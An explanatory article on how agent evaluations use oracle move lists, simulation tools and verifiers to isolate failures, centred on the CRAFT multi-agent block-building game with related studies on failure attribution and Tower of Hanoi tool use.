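# Oracle moves and open exploration in language-model agent evaluations

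## Action spaces, oracles and free action in agent evaluations

In an agent evaluation, a language model carries out a task through a series of actions instead of answering a single question. It might steer a character through a building, repair a program or put up a structure with a partner. In most such tests the model composes its own moves, but some evaluators narrow the choice to a few helpful moves, which a program with access to the answer works out at each step. *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026), for example, gives up to five such moves a turn to a model that builds from other models' descriptions. Evaluators do this to diagnose failures. If the list handles one part of the task, the remaining failures should come from elsewhere, and their source should be easier to find.

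### The loop and the action space

An agent works in a loop. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop in games, where the environment produces an observation, the agent interprets it and acts, and the action changes the environment, which then produces the next observation. The feedback can be detailed, such as a new view of the whole board, or as brief as the words "move successful".

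The action space is the set of moves an agent can make at a given step. It can be as small as four directions on a grid or practically endless, as in a text adventure, where the player types commands. Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas (2021) point out in *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* that such a game accepts any string of characters but recognizes only a tiny subset of them.

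Agents also tend to observe only part of the environment's state and have to infer the rest. When several agents work together, each may have different information, and talking is often the only way to pool it.

In a small example, a speaker and a listener sit across a table from each other and work with a board of nine cells. The speaker has a picture of the finished arrangement and can talk, but cannot touch anything. The listener has blocks in four colours but cannot see the picture. A move puts one block in one cell, so the listener's action space has 36 moves. Two cells are already filled correctly. Three blocks are still missing: a red one at one end of the row by the window, a blue one in the centre and a green one in the row by the door. The speaker says, "Red block, left end of the row by the window." The listener puts it at the other end.

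### The attribution problem

A block is now in the wrong place, and there are at least four possible explanations. The speaker may have misread the picture, in which case no listener could have got it right. The speaker may have known the right cell but failed to say whose left was meant. The two may have agreed ten turns earlier that "left" always means the speaker's left, and the listener lost track of this. Or the listener may have understood the instruction but written down the wrong coordinates. All four errors lower the final score by the same amount. Errors can also cancel out. If the speaker confuses left with right and the listener reverses the instruction, the block ends up where it belongs.

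Deciding which part of a system caused a failure is the attribution problem. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) formalize it for teams of language-model agents that act in turns in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. An action in a failed run is a decisive error if the run would succeed when that action is replaced with a correct one, everything before it is kept, and the later steps are allowed to adjust. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause by convention. In the block example, if the speaker's message was vague, either a clearer message or a better guess by the listener would have saved the run, but the convention attributes the failure to the speaker because the speaker acted first.

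Applying the definition by hand is slow. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling 184 failures for Zhang and colleagues, and were at first unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. When language models did the same task in 2025, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

Later models may well read transcripts better than that. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that even a careful reader cannot tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They propose returning to a saved point in the run, changing only the suspected cause, and letting the agent continue.

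Two methods do roughly this. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a right move would have made the run succeed. It generates several corrected versions of a step, re-executes what follows, and attributes the failure to the step if at least one correction turns failure into success. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) resamples the step from the same agent and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts, to test whether the outcome depended on which of its likely moves the agent happened to make.

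Re-running from a snapshot can also mislead if the snapshot omits part of the environment's state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of a test environment whose tools fail at random, restored them, and compared the continuation with the live run. The snapshots were identical byte for byte, yet the continuations diverged in 9 of 24 cases at a low failure rate and in 20 of 24 at a higher one, because the snapshot left out the position of the random-number stream. Restoring that position removed every divergence.

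Narrowing an agent's choice of moves is the same kind of intervention, except that the evaluators supply the correct part in advance at every step, instead of repairing one step of a run that has already gone wrong.

### How much each intervention gives away

An oracle is a program in the evaluation that has access to the hidden state or the goal and supplies correct information from it. On the block board, the oracle has access to the speaker's picture.

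A legal move is one the environment will accept, whether or not it helps. If the board rejects a second block in a full cell, seven cells remain open and 28 of the 36 moves are legal, nearly all of them useless. An oracle move is a candidate that the oracle has verified to bring the task closer to its goal, and there are three of those. The literature does not always keep the terms separate. A table caption in *CRAFT* refers to the oracle moves as "legal". Most of the listener's task is to find the oracle moves among the legal ones.

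One can get a feel for how much an intervention gives away by imagining a listener that hears nothing and picks at random.

| What the listener gets | Moves to pick from | Chance that a random pick helps |
|---|---|---|
| Free action | 36 | 8% |
| List of legal moves | 28 | 11% |
| Simulation tool, five trials, progress reported | 36, of which five tried first | 37% |
| List of oracle moves | 3 | 100% |
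| Hint naming the best move | 1 | 100% |

Free action means that the agent composes its own moves instead of choosing from a list of candidates. In open exploration, the agent can also try things out to learn how the environment works. For example, a listener told to put a red block on the left could set it down and see whether the speaker objects, to learn whether "left" means the speaker's left or its own. An agent with free action may still be unable to explore like this if turns are tightly limited or moves can't be undone.

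A simulation tool reports what a proposed move would do without carrying it out. Its place in the table depends on what it reports. If it reports only whether the block would stay in place, it provides no more information than a list of legal moves, one move per query. If it also reports whether the board would be closer to the finished picture, every query uses the oracle, and a listener with enough queries could reconstruct the whole list of oracle moves. The 37% in the table is for a listener that tests five different moves at random and plays a helpful one if it has found any.

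The last two rows differ in how much they leave for the speaker to do. A hint naming the best move leaves nothing, while a list of three oracle moves still requires the listener to work out which one the speaker had in mind, if the evaluation instructs it to pick that one. This is much easier than working out the move without the list. A message needs about 5.2 bits to single out one of 36 moves, which here means giving a colour and a cell, but only 1.6 bits to single out one of three, for which "the red one" is enough. A speaker who never manages to describe a location could therefore look as good as one who always does.

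Because every item on the candidate list helps, the structure can grow steadily even if the listener ignores the speaker. Evaluators can check for this with a no-message control, in which the listener gets the list but no messages. The listener's progress in this run shows how much is possible with the list alone.

### Hard and soft restriction

Evaluators can enforce a list or merely offer it. Under a hard restriction the agent can only choose from the list it is given. Under a soft restriction the list, or a single hint, appears as advice, and other moves stay possible. Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, use a notation that makes the difference easy to see. They write the agent's choice at step *t* as

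*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *x*, *h*ₜ₋₁ ),

where π is the agent's policy, *x* is the description of the task and *h*ₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier actions and observations. A hard restriction shrinks the set that *a*ₜ can come from. A soft restriction leaves that set alone and adds text to what the agent reads.

Text games offer a clear case of the hard kind. Osborne and colleagues describe how a designer can convert a game of typed commands into one where the player ranks a fixed set of options and so doesn't need to compose a valid command. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the soft kind, putting a route planner's suggestion into the prompt of an agent walking around a grid.

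Under a soft restriction, an agent's score also depends on how well it takes advice. Most of the models that Shindo and colleagues tested scored below 0.5 on path efficiency, the ratio of the optimal number of steps to the number taken, even when they were shown the optimal next step. Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that their own design also relies on the model to follow the hints it receives. A poor score may therefore mean that the supplied skill was not the bottleneck, or that the agent made little use of the help.

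A useful measure is oracle adherence, the share of turns on which the agent carries out an oracle move. Under a hard restriction to oracle moves, adherence is 100% by construction, provided the agent moves at all, so it gives no information about the agent. Under a soft restriction it is informative but ambiguous, because it rises both when messages are clear and when the listener simply trusts the list.

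### Replacing components with correct output

Researchers were supplying the correct output for one part of a system to test the rest before language-model agents existed. *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems*, by Rayner, Carter and colleagues in the mid-1990s, studied a system that translated spoken English into spoken Swedish in a series of stages. Judges checked each stage's output on 1,001 utterances, corrected it where they could, and restarted the system from the corrected version.

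Speech recognition got 789 utterances right, and the next stage, linguistic analysis, succeeded on 89.5% of them. The judges then replaced the 212 misrecognised utterances with correct transcripts. At the same success rate, analysis would have succeeded on about 190 of these, but it succeeded on only 135, or 63.7%. Utterances that were hard to recognise were also harder to analyse, even when transcribed correctly. Perfect recognition would therefore have produced fewer additional translations than the recogniser's error rate suggested. Similarly, a block arrangement that is hard to describe may also be hard to build, in which case supplying good moves would help least on the boards where the description failed.

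Researchers in parsing, where a program works out a sentence's grammatical structure through a series of decisions, already used "oracle" for a source of correct decisions. *Tackling Error Propagation through Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a procedure that corrects one wrong decision, parses the sentence again, and repeats until the result is right. If a parse with five errors needs only two corrections, the other three errors were consequences of earlier ones.

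Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, used people as the oracle. They studied a system that captions images in three stages. A detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model composes candidate captions from them, and a reranker chooses among the candidates. Crowd workers corrected the output of one stage, and the researchers ran the remaining stages on the correction. Without corrections, 57.8% of 1,000 captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector raised this to 68.0%, correcting the language model to 59.3%, and correcting the reranker to 73.6%. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9%. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

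Some corrections made the captions worse. When workers fixed only the detector's words for activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell to 57.1%. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After the word list was corrected, the language model produced a caption about a person, because it gave a bear in glasses a low probability. The language model had adapted to the detector's mistakes. The reranker experiment was also limited, as any choice from a list is, by the options available. Workers chose from ten captions, and for about a fifth of the images none of the ten was satisfactory.

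### The question behind a restricted score

Rakhsha and colleagues ask how an agent would perform if an oracle did one part of the job perfectly. Every restricted score measures this kind of counterfactual performance, which differs from how well the agent actually performs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite results for both from ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents repair a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the evaluators reset the code to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when they had to continue from the code left by earlier repairs.

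A developer who wants to know whether the agent can repair a bug in clean code needs the first figure, while someone about to give the agent a long maintenance job needs the second. Inherited mistakes cause the 22.4-point gap between the two, and measuring that gap requires both runs.

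## CRAFT: giving the Builder oracle moves to isolate communication

CRAFT is a construction game for four language-model agents. Three of them, the Directors, each see part of a target structure. The fourth, the Builder, is the only one who can handle the blocks. The game adapts a task for people from *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026), in which a builder used large Lego blocks to build what three directors described. The task ended when all three directors agreed that the structure matched their views. Nath and colleagues keep these roles but add an oracle, which gives the Builder a short list of helpful moves on most turns. They want the outcome to depend on how well the Directors communicate, and as little as possible on the Builder's skill.

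### The task

The board is a 3×3 grid, and each cell can hold a stack of up to three layers. Blocks come in five colours and two sizes. A small block fills one cell, and a large one covers two neighbouring cells on the same layer. Coordinates give the row and then the column, both counted from 0, so from the Builder's seat (0,0) is the far left corner and (2,2) is the near right one.

Each Director sees one wall of the target. D1 sees the left column, D2 the far row and D3 the right column, and these views overlap only at the two far corners. A large block can look small to a Director who sees only its end. In one target, a large orange block lies across (0,0) and (0,1) on the bottom layer. D2 sees the whole block, but D1 sees what looks like a small one. If both describe what they see, the Builder gets two different instructions for the same block.

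Two cells, (1,1) and (2,1), are on none of the three walls. According to an appendix, D2 can see them, but the list of cells in D2's view omits them, and the Builder's prompt describes them as invisible to every Director. The seven wall cells always hold three layers, which makes 21 blocks if a large block counts once for each cell it covers. The two inner cells hold up to two layers each. Since the 20 targets average 23.2 blocks, no Director can see roughly 9% of a typical target. The oracle has access to the whole target and can list moves for these cells too, so a Builder who fills them correctly does so either by using the list or by luck.

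A game starts from an empty board and lasts up to 20 turns. On each turn, one to three randomly selected Directors speak, two on average. Each writes private reasoning and then a public message. The Builder sees the board and the current turn's messages, then places one block, removes one or asks for clarification. A faultless game fits into 20 turns only because large blocks fill two places at once, and a misplaced block uses up at least two turns, one to place it and one to remove it. The agents finished the structure before the last turn in 16 of 300 games.

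### How the oracle makes its list

At every turn, the oracle compares the stack in each cell with the corresponding stack in the target. If the stack is too short, the candidate move is to place the next required block, specifying its colour, size and, for a large block, its second cell. If the stack is too tall, or is the right height but contains a wrong block, the candidate move is to remove the top block. In the second case, the top block may be correct, with the wrong block beneath it.

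The rule for stacks that are too tall can apply only to the two inner cells, because every wall cell has three layers in the target and the game allows no stack higher than three.

The oracle then tries each candidate on a copy of the game. It keeps a move only if the game engine accepts it and the result is structurally correct. This check matters most for large blocks, which must rest on two stacks of equal height.

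If more than five candidates remain, the oracle samples five. The random seed depends only on the structure and the turn number, so two teams at the same turn get the same list if their boards are identical and different lists once their boards differ.

The Builder's prompt lists the candidates in a short code. For instance, "PLACE gs @ (0,1) layer 0" means placing a small green block on the bottom layer of cell (0,1). According to the paper's appendix, the Builder should pick the candidate that at least one Director seems to be asking for, and ask for clarification if no candidate clearly matches. It must also say which Directors it followed and whether they agreed.

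Earlier mistakes leave some boards with no verified move. Oracle moves were available on 83% to 92% of turns on average, depending on which model played the Directors. On the other turns, the Builder had to rely on the messages alone.

### One turn from board to choice

The target in this example is one that Nath and colleagues describe, and the half-built board is invented.

| Cell | On the board, from the bottom up | Candidate |
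|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (0,1) | One large orange block across both | Place a large red block across both, middle layer |
| (0,2) | Large red, small red, small yellow | Remove the yellow block, which should be blue |
| (1,0) | Small red | Place a large yellow block across (1,0) and (2,0), middle layer |
| (1,1) | The one block that belongs there, with a small blue block on top | Remove the blue block |
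| (1,2) | The other half of the large red block in (0,2) | Place a small yellow block, middle layer |
| (2,0) | Empty | Place a small green block, bottom layer |
| (2,1) | Complete | None |
| (2,2) | Empty | Place a small red block, bottom layer |

The comparison produces seven candidate moves. Placing the large yellow block fails the simulated check because (2,0) is still empty and one end of the block would be unsupported. The sampler then drops one of the remaining six moves, say the large red block.

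On this turn, D1 asks for a small green block in the bottom right corner of its wall, and D3 asks the Builder to remove the yellow block from the top left corner of D3's wall. Without a list, the Builder would have to work out that D1's right-hand corner is (2,0) and D3's left-hand corner is (0,2), then count the layers. With the list, "green" is enough to identify D1's move, since only one candidate places a green block. Both requests match a candidate, so the Builder can choose either one. If the sampler had dropped the green block instead of the large red one, D1's request would have been just as correct but would have matched nothing on the list.

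On the empty board at the start of a game, the Builder has 105 legal placements. Blocks come in five colours, and a small block can go in any of nine cells (45 placements), while a large one can go across any of twelve pairs of neighbouring cells (60 placements). A list of five candidates therefore cuts the information a message needs to identify one placement from roughly 6.7 bits to 2.3.

### Why the Builder gets help

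Nath and colleagues tested 15 models as Directors, always with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the Builder. This comparison is fair only if the Builder's mistakes hurt all Directors about equally, and they may not. For example, a Builder that miscounts layers does more damage to a team whose Directors give instructions about tall stacks. Nath and colleagues argue that the Builder's own reasoning adds variation unrelated to how well the Directors communicate. The list of oracle moves is meant to remove that variation, because the Builder no longer has to work out which moves would bring the board closer to the target.

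CRAFT also cites research suggesting that language models are better at interpreting messages than at producing them, which is why it lets the Directors write whatever they like and narrows the Builder's choices instead. CRAFT includes a tool for simulating moves too, but settled on oracle moves after some initial experiments.

Nath and colleagues hypothesize that if communication is the bottleneck, scores will still vary widely between Director models when the Builder has verified moves to choose from. But scores would also vary widely if some Directors misread their own walls and then clearly described that mistaken reading. As the researchers acknowledge in the appendix, both reasoning and communication failures lower completion. At best, the list of verified moves separates the Directors' errors from the Builder's. To separate reasoning from communication within a Director, Nath and colleagues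 have a language model grade the private reasoning and the public message independently.

### The speaker model

The paper's account of good communication builds on the Bounded Pragmatic Speaker, a model by Khanh Nguyen. A speaker wants to get a meaning *z* across in a context *c*, and chooses a message *u* with probability

*S*(*u* | *z*, *c*) ∝ *S*₀(*u* | *z*, *c*) · *L*(*z* | *u*, *c*).

*S*₀ is the probability that the speaker would come up with the message, and *L* is the probability that an imagined listener would recover the intended meaning from it. Suppose D1 would come up with "put the green one in the corner" with probability 0.6 and a full description with probability 0.3. If the listener would understand the short message with probability 0.3 and the full one with probability 0.9, the products of *S*₀ and *L* are 0.18 and 0.27, so D1 prefers the full description.

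In CRAFT, a Director's intended meaning is the difference between its view of the target and the current board. Nath and colleagues extend the formula to three Directors with one shared listener:

*P*(*u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ | *z*, *c*) ∝ *S*₁(*u*₁ | *z*₁, *c*₁) · *S*₂(*u*₂ | *z*₂, *c*₂) · *S*₃(*u*₃ | *z*₃, *c*₃) · *L*(*z* | *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃, *c*).

Here *P* is the best joint policy for the three Directors. Each of the first three factors describes what one Director would tend to say given its own view and context, and the last describes how well the messages work together. A good Director tells the Builder what it still needs to know and has not heard from another Director. Three clear messages can still be a poor set, for example if they all describe the same block.

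However, the paper's formula for the shared listener does not quite capture this. It sets

*L* ∝ exp(λ₁*R*₁ + λ₂*R*₂ + λ₃*R*₃),

where each *R* is a reward for the progress due to one Director's message and each λ is a weight. Each reward depends only on that Director's message, the board and the target. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the shared listener splits into three separate ones, and the paper's own proof makes use of this. Two Directors who give the same useful instruction would both earn the full reward. Any pressure against repeating each other has to come from the first three factors, since each Director's context includes what the others have said.

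### Two definitions of communication failure

In the paper's first version, a turn is a communication failure when the list contained oracle moves "but the builder did not select one". The definition adds that the Directors failed to make the correct answer identifiable. This definition makes failures easy to count from the game logs, but it assumes that the Directors caused them.

The later version uses the speaker model instead. A communication failure occurs when the shared listener assigns too little probability to the intended meaning even though that meaning was reachable, meaning that the oracle had a verified move towards the target from the current board. This condition avoids blaming Directors when no such move exists.

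The same move can be a communication failure under one definition but not the other. Suppose D1 describes the green block perfectly, and the Builder picks the right cell but the wrong layer. This is a failure under the first definition because the Builder did not select an oracle move, but not under the later one, because a competent listener would have understood. Now suppose the Directors' messages are useless and the Builder picks an oracle move at random. This is a failure only under the later definition.

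The later definition is closer to what people usually mean by communication, but a log alone can't show whether it is met, because it depends on what an ideal listener would believe. The paper also gives no probability threshold for that belief. In practice, a language-model grader reads the messages and judges whether a rational builder could have identified an oracle move from them.

### An oracle without lookahead

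The oracle checks one move at a time and does not plan a route to the finished structure. Nath and colleagues see this as part of the design, because the Directors still have to coordinate over many turns for progress to accumulate.

Planning ahead would add nothing as long as every block on the board is correct. The lowest unfinished layer always has room for one of its missing blocks, so a Builder that played only oracle moves could never get stuck. The lack of lookahead starts to matter once the board contains a wrong block.

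If the bottom block of a wall cell is wrong and nothing is on top of it yet, the stack is still shorter than the target's, so the oracle proposes placing the next required block, which buries the mistake. Under the rules in the appendix, the oracle proposes a removal from this cell only when the stack has reached its full height. A Director can therefore sensibly ask for the wrong block to be removed when no move on the oracle's list matches that request.

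The oracle can then get stuck in a loop when repairing a stack. If the stack has three blocks and only the bottom one is wrong, the oracle proposes removing the correct block at the top. The stack is then one block short, so on the next turn the oracle proposes putting the same block back. Taken literally, the rules would alternate between these two moves forever. The game logs are at least consistent with an oracle that is slow to propose repairs. Placements made up 95.4% of its moves, and removals became common only after about turn 10. Nath and colleagues attribute the late rise in removals to errors building up on the board, which would also contribute.

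### Why the restriction is soft

Nath and colleagues describe the Builder as having a restricted action space. In their appendix, they correctly write that the list of moves eliminates physically invalid moves "to some extent". A few lines earlier, they overstate this by writing that the list rules out invalid positions, wrong layers and illegal spans "by construction".

The Builder writes out a complete command, with an action, a block, a cell and a layer, instead of choosing a candidate by number. The engine tries to carry out whatever the Builder writes, so the command can contain a move that isn't on the candidate list. The prompt also includes the rule "If 2+ directors agree on a block or position, do that first," which can conflict with the list because the move they agree on doesn't have to be a candidate.

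They conflicted in one game where Qwen-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, played the Directors and an early mistake had left the board in need of repair. A large orange block lay on the middle layer, across (0,0) and (1,0). D1 wanted it removed but kept saying it was on the bottom layer, which held a blue block at (1,0). On turn 10, the Builder followed D1 and tried to remove the bottom block from (1,0), but the engine rejected the move because another block lay on top. On turns 13 and 14, two Directors supported the removal, and the Builder tried the same move again, which the engine again rejected. The Builder could have worked out the right layer, since the prompt instructs it to count layers from the board and never to trust the Directors' numbers.

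All this time, the oracle's top candidate was to place a small green block at (0,0), on top of the orange one. The move was legal and would have counted as progress. But Nath and colleagues comment that nobody gave the correct instruction, which was to remove the orange block from the middle layer. The Directors had the right repair in mind but the wrong layer, and if the Builder had followed the oracle's top candidate, it would have covered the block that needed to be removed.

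The prompt also forbids the Builder from retrying a failed move without comment. But a Builder that reads only the current turn's messages cannot reliably identify a move it has already tried.

The totals show the same pattern as this game. Every candidate has passed a simulation on the current board, so if the engine rejects a move, the Builder did not copy it correctly from the list. When oracle moves were available, the engine rejected the Builder's move on about 10% of turns with Qwen-7B playing the Directors and on 47% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. On another 2% to 23% of turns, depending on the Director model, the Builder made a legal move that did not match the oracle's. Oracle adherence ranged from about 40% to 82%. If the Builder could only choose moves from the list, adherence would have been 100%, apart from turns spent asking for clarification.

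For each Director model, the Builder asked for clarification at most once in about 400 turns, although the appendix tells it to ask when no candidate clearly matches. People doing the original Lego task asked questions much more often. In one exchange, the builder and the directors made 23 short utterances, many of them questions, before the builder removed a block. In CRAFT, a question uses up one of the 20 turns, which may discourage the Builder from asking.

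Some of the Builder's errors look like failed attempts to combine a message with the list. In one game, a Director asked for a small yellow block when the oracle's move was a large one. The Builder wrote down a large yellow block, probably because it had seen one among the candidates, but left out the second cell, without which a large block always fails. The Director named the wrong size, but the Builder also failed to copy a listed move correctly, so counting the whole turn as a communication failure leaves out the Builder's error.

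A Builder can do very well with a list of oracle moves when no one is giving it other instructions. A follow-up, *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026), gave a single Builder all three views of the target and three oracle moves per step, with no Directors. Starting from boards that were about 30% complete on average, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini both finished with over 92% of the blocks in place. In a second condition, Directors had to give instructions and every agent could see all three views, and completion fell to between 40% and 46%. The drop doesn't isolate the effect of communication, because the Builder in the second condition had a simulation tool instead of the oracle's list.

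## Simulation tools as an alternative to oracle moves

CRAFT's simulation tool, simulate_move, lets the Builder try out moves before committing to one, but Nath and colleagues report no results with it. They preferred the list of oracle moves because it restricts the Builder's action space, which makes the experiment more controlled. They acknowledge that the list also has a drawback, because agents in the real world don't have access to the right answer and may need to explore possible moves.

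### How simulate_move works

According to the tool's prompt, the Builder should simulate each Director's instruction once, exactly as given. Each call returns whether the move is possible and a "progress" value, and the Builder submits the move with the most progress. If a move is impossible, the tool returns a hint about which part of the command to fix. The Builder may then change only that part and try once more. It may not invent a new move after simulating, and it should not ask for clarification just because the Directors disagree. Evaluators limit the number of calls.

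Such a hint might have helped the Qwen-32B team in which D1 kept naming the wrong layer for the large block it wanted removed. The hint could have pointed the Builder to the right layer. However, a command to remove a large block must also name its second cell, and the prompt allows only one retry. The team's score could have gone up without any improvement in what D1 said.

The paper does not include the tool's code, but it defines overall progress as the average of three scores:

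- the share of the target's blocks that are exactly in place
- the overlap between the blocks in each cell and the blocks that belong there, in any order
- the share of cells that hold exactly the right set of blocks

All three compare the board with the hidden target. If simulate_move reports this average, it is an oracle that the agent queries instead of one that provides a list.

Choosing the move that raises progress most also favours placing blocks over removing them. Suppose 10 of a target's 23 blocks are in place and the board also has one wrong block. Removing the wrong block raises progress by about 0.006, while placing another correct block raises it by about 0.028. If one Director asks for the removal and another for the placement, the Builder will put off the removal. Removing a correct block to reach a wrong one beneath it even lowers progress.

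### Finding a colour without any message

A Builder could use this tool to build without listening to anyone. In the target from the previous section's worked turn, the near right corner, (2,2), holds small red, green and orange blocks, from the bottom up. Suppose the board is empty, no Director has spoken, and the Builder knows that the bottom block is small but not which of the five colours it is. It simulates one colour after another on the bottom layer.

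| Call | Colour | Change in progress | What the Builder learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue | 0 | This cell has no small blue block |
| 2 | Green | +0.01 | Small green belongs in this cell, but higher up |
| 3 | Yellow | 0 | This cell has no small yellow block |
| 4 | Red | +0.03 | Small red is the bottom block |

Four calls are always enough to find the colour, because if the first four colours are wrong, the fifth must be right. The Builder needs 2.8 calls on average, since it can stop as soon as it finds the colour. With fewer calls, it can guess among the colours it has not ruled out, so each call adds 20 percentage points to its chance of being right, from 20% with no calls to 100% with four. A game lasts 20 turns, so a Builder that knew where small blocks belonged could place one correctly every turn with about 56 calls and no messages.

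The prompt forbids this kind of search. If the Builder obeys and simulates only what the Directors ask for, it learns only whether their requests are good, and a team with useless messages makes little progress. In this respect the tool would be a better test of communication than the list of oracle moves, from which the Builder can pick any candidate and still make progress. But the rule is only an instruction, so evaluators would have to enforce it in code or check the logs for violations. A no-message control would also need to give the Builder the same number of calls.

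### Simulators that know only the physics

A simulator can also be limited to reporting only whether a move is physically possible. In the example above, it would report all five colours as possible, and the Builder's chance of picking the right one would stay at 20% however many calls the Builder made.

Such a tool would still help with layers. A new block always goes on top of a stack, so once the Builder has the right cell, physics alone determines the layer. In CRAFT, wrong layers were the most common failure for most Director models. They accounted for 6% to 37% of the turns on which oracle moves were available, depending on the model.

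With Claude Sonnet 4.6 playing the Directors, the engine rejected the Builder's move on 32% of these turns, for reasons such as a wrong layer. A physics-only simulator could have flagged each of these moves beforehand. On another 23% of turns, the Builder made a legal move that matched none of the oracle's moves, usually because the cell or colour was wrong. The simulator would not have flagged any of these, although a few may have been helpful moves that the sampler had left off the list.

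### Verifiers for agents with divided information

*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures how much different kinds of checking help. In its game, two agents sit on opposite sides of a table with a bin in each corner. They have to put four to six objects in the correct bins, which they work out from clues, such as that two objects go in the same row. Each agent has only some of the clues and can reach only the two bins on its own side and a shared area in the middle, so it has to hand over any object that belongs on the other side. On each turn, an agent moves an object, shares a clue, asks about an object or passes. The pair has 30 steps to finish.

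Peng and colleagues compared four conditions, in which agents could share clues and ask for them, only share, only ask and answer, or do neither. They fine-tuned small open-weight models on solved games and tested them on 300 new games per condition.

At each step, an agent with a verifier produced four candidate actions and carried out the first one that passed. The researchers tried three verifiers:

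- The affordance verifier checks physics only, such as whether the object is where the agent thinks it is and within reach.
- The communication verifier rejects pointless messages, such as a clue the partner already has.
- The reasoning verifier does both and also combines clues. If A and B share a row, and B and C share a row, it infers that A and C do too, and it rejects placements that don't fit.

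The table gives the percentage of games that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, solved when it wrote out its reasoning before acting.

| What agents could do | No verifier | Affordance | Communication | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share and ask | 58.7 | 65.7 | 65.0 | 89.3 |
| Share only | 37.0 | 38.7 | 46.0 | 65.3 |
| Ask only | 56.7 | 62.3 | 55.3 | 82.7 |
| Neither | 38.3 | 42.7 | – | 54.3 |

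Checking physics added 2 to 7 points. The standard error of each figure is just under 3 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The reasoning verifier added 16 to 31 points. With this verifier, GPT-4o without fine-tuning improved from 51% to 80% when it could share and ask.

The reasoning verifier seems to work only from clues the agent already knows. If so, it does some of the agent's deduction without revealing anything hidden, so it is not an oracle. The error counts are consistent with this. When Llama 3.1 8B could share and ask, it misapplied the clues on 28% of steps without the verifier and 14% with it. Attempts to move an object from a place where it wasn't fell from 8% to 3% of steps, and needless sharing fell from 14% to 10%. Steps with no error rose from 44% to 67%. Some of the remaining errors were ones the verifier checks for, presumably because all four candidates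 were sometimes bad.

The highest success rate came from agents that could not communicate. Llama 3 8B, acting without written reasoning, solved 81% of games in this setting, and 98% with the reasoning verifier. When the same model could share and ask, it solved 14% without the verifier and 32% with it. The agents could succeed without communicating because the environment rejects any object placed in the wrong bin. With only four bins, a pair that tries them one by one finds the right one after at most three rejections. The environment therefore acts as an oracle, and each attempted placement is a query. Some of the games used for fine-tuning demonstrated this strategy of trying bins one by one.

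Peng and colleagues conclude that silent agents can succeed without really understanding the rules. In the error analysis, silent agents misapplied clues on 27% of steps, about as often as agents that could share and ask for information. Success in silence also depends on the model, since Qwen2.5-7B solved only 35% of games that way. When 12 people played with the agents, they finished every game. They needed 1.86 times the optimal number of steps with a silent partner, compared with 1.33 to 1.41 times when the partner could communicate.

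### The Tower of Hanoi with and without tools

When a puzzle has no hidden information, a tool can't leak any, so it is easier to see which work the tool does for the model. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 8,191 for thirteen.

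In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple asked reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, to list every move without tools. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks. With eight disks, they typically made their first wrong move after about 40 moves, well before they reached their output limit.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, objected that the original results could come from the experimental setup rather than from a limit on reasoning itself. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that a long Tower of Hanoi solution can still be easy, because each move takes only a trivial decision. In a preliminary test, several models wrote a program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list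 of moves would have 32,767 entries.

*Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) made the comparison more systematically, testing DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 3 and the reasoning versions of both on the same puzzles, five times per puzzle size. Without tools, none of the four models solved Hanoi with nine or more disks in any attempt. When the models could write a Python program and have an interpreter run it, all four succeeded every time, up to 13 disks.

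In another condition, the models wrote a program in pseudocode and worked through it themselves, without an interpreter. They again failed every time at nine disks or more. The prompts in the two conditions were not identical, but the result suggests that the models needed the interpreter to carry out the program's steps.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time in an environment that blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each move. This environment gave the same feedback as a physics-only simulator and also kept track of the disks, but it was not a simulation tool because the moves were real.

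| Condition | Left to the model | Done by a program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of moves | Strategy, tracking, every move | Nothing | 0 of 5 at nine or more disks, all four models |
| Pseudocode | The program and its execution | Nothing | 0 of 5 at nine or more disks, all four models |
| Interactive board | The choice of each move | Tracking and legality | Failure at fewer disks than with the full list, both models |
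| Python interpreter | The program | Tracking and every move | 5 of 5 up to 13 disks, all four models |

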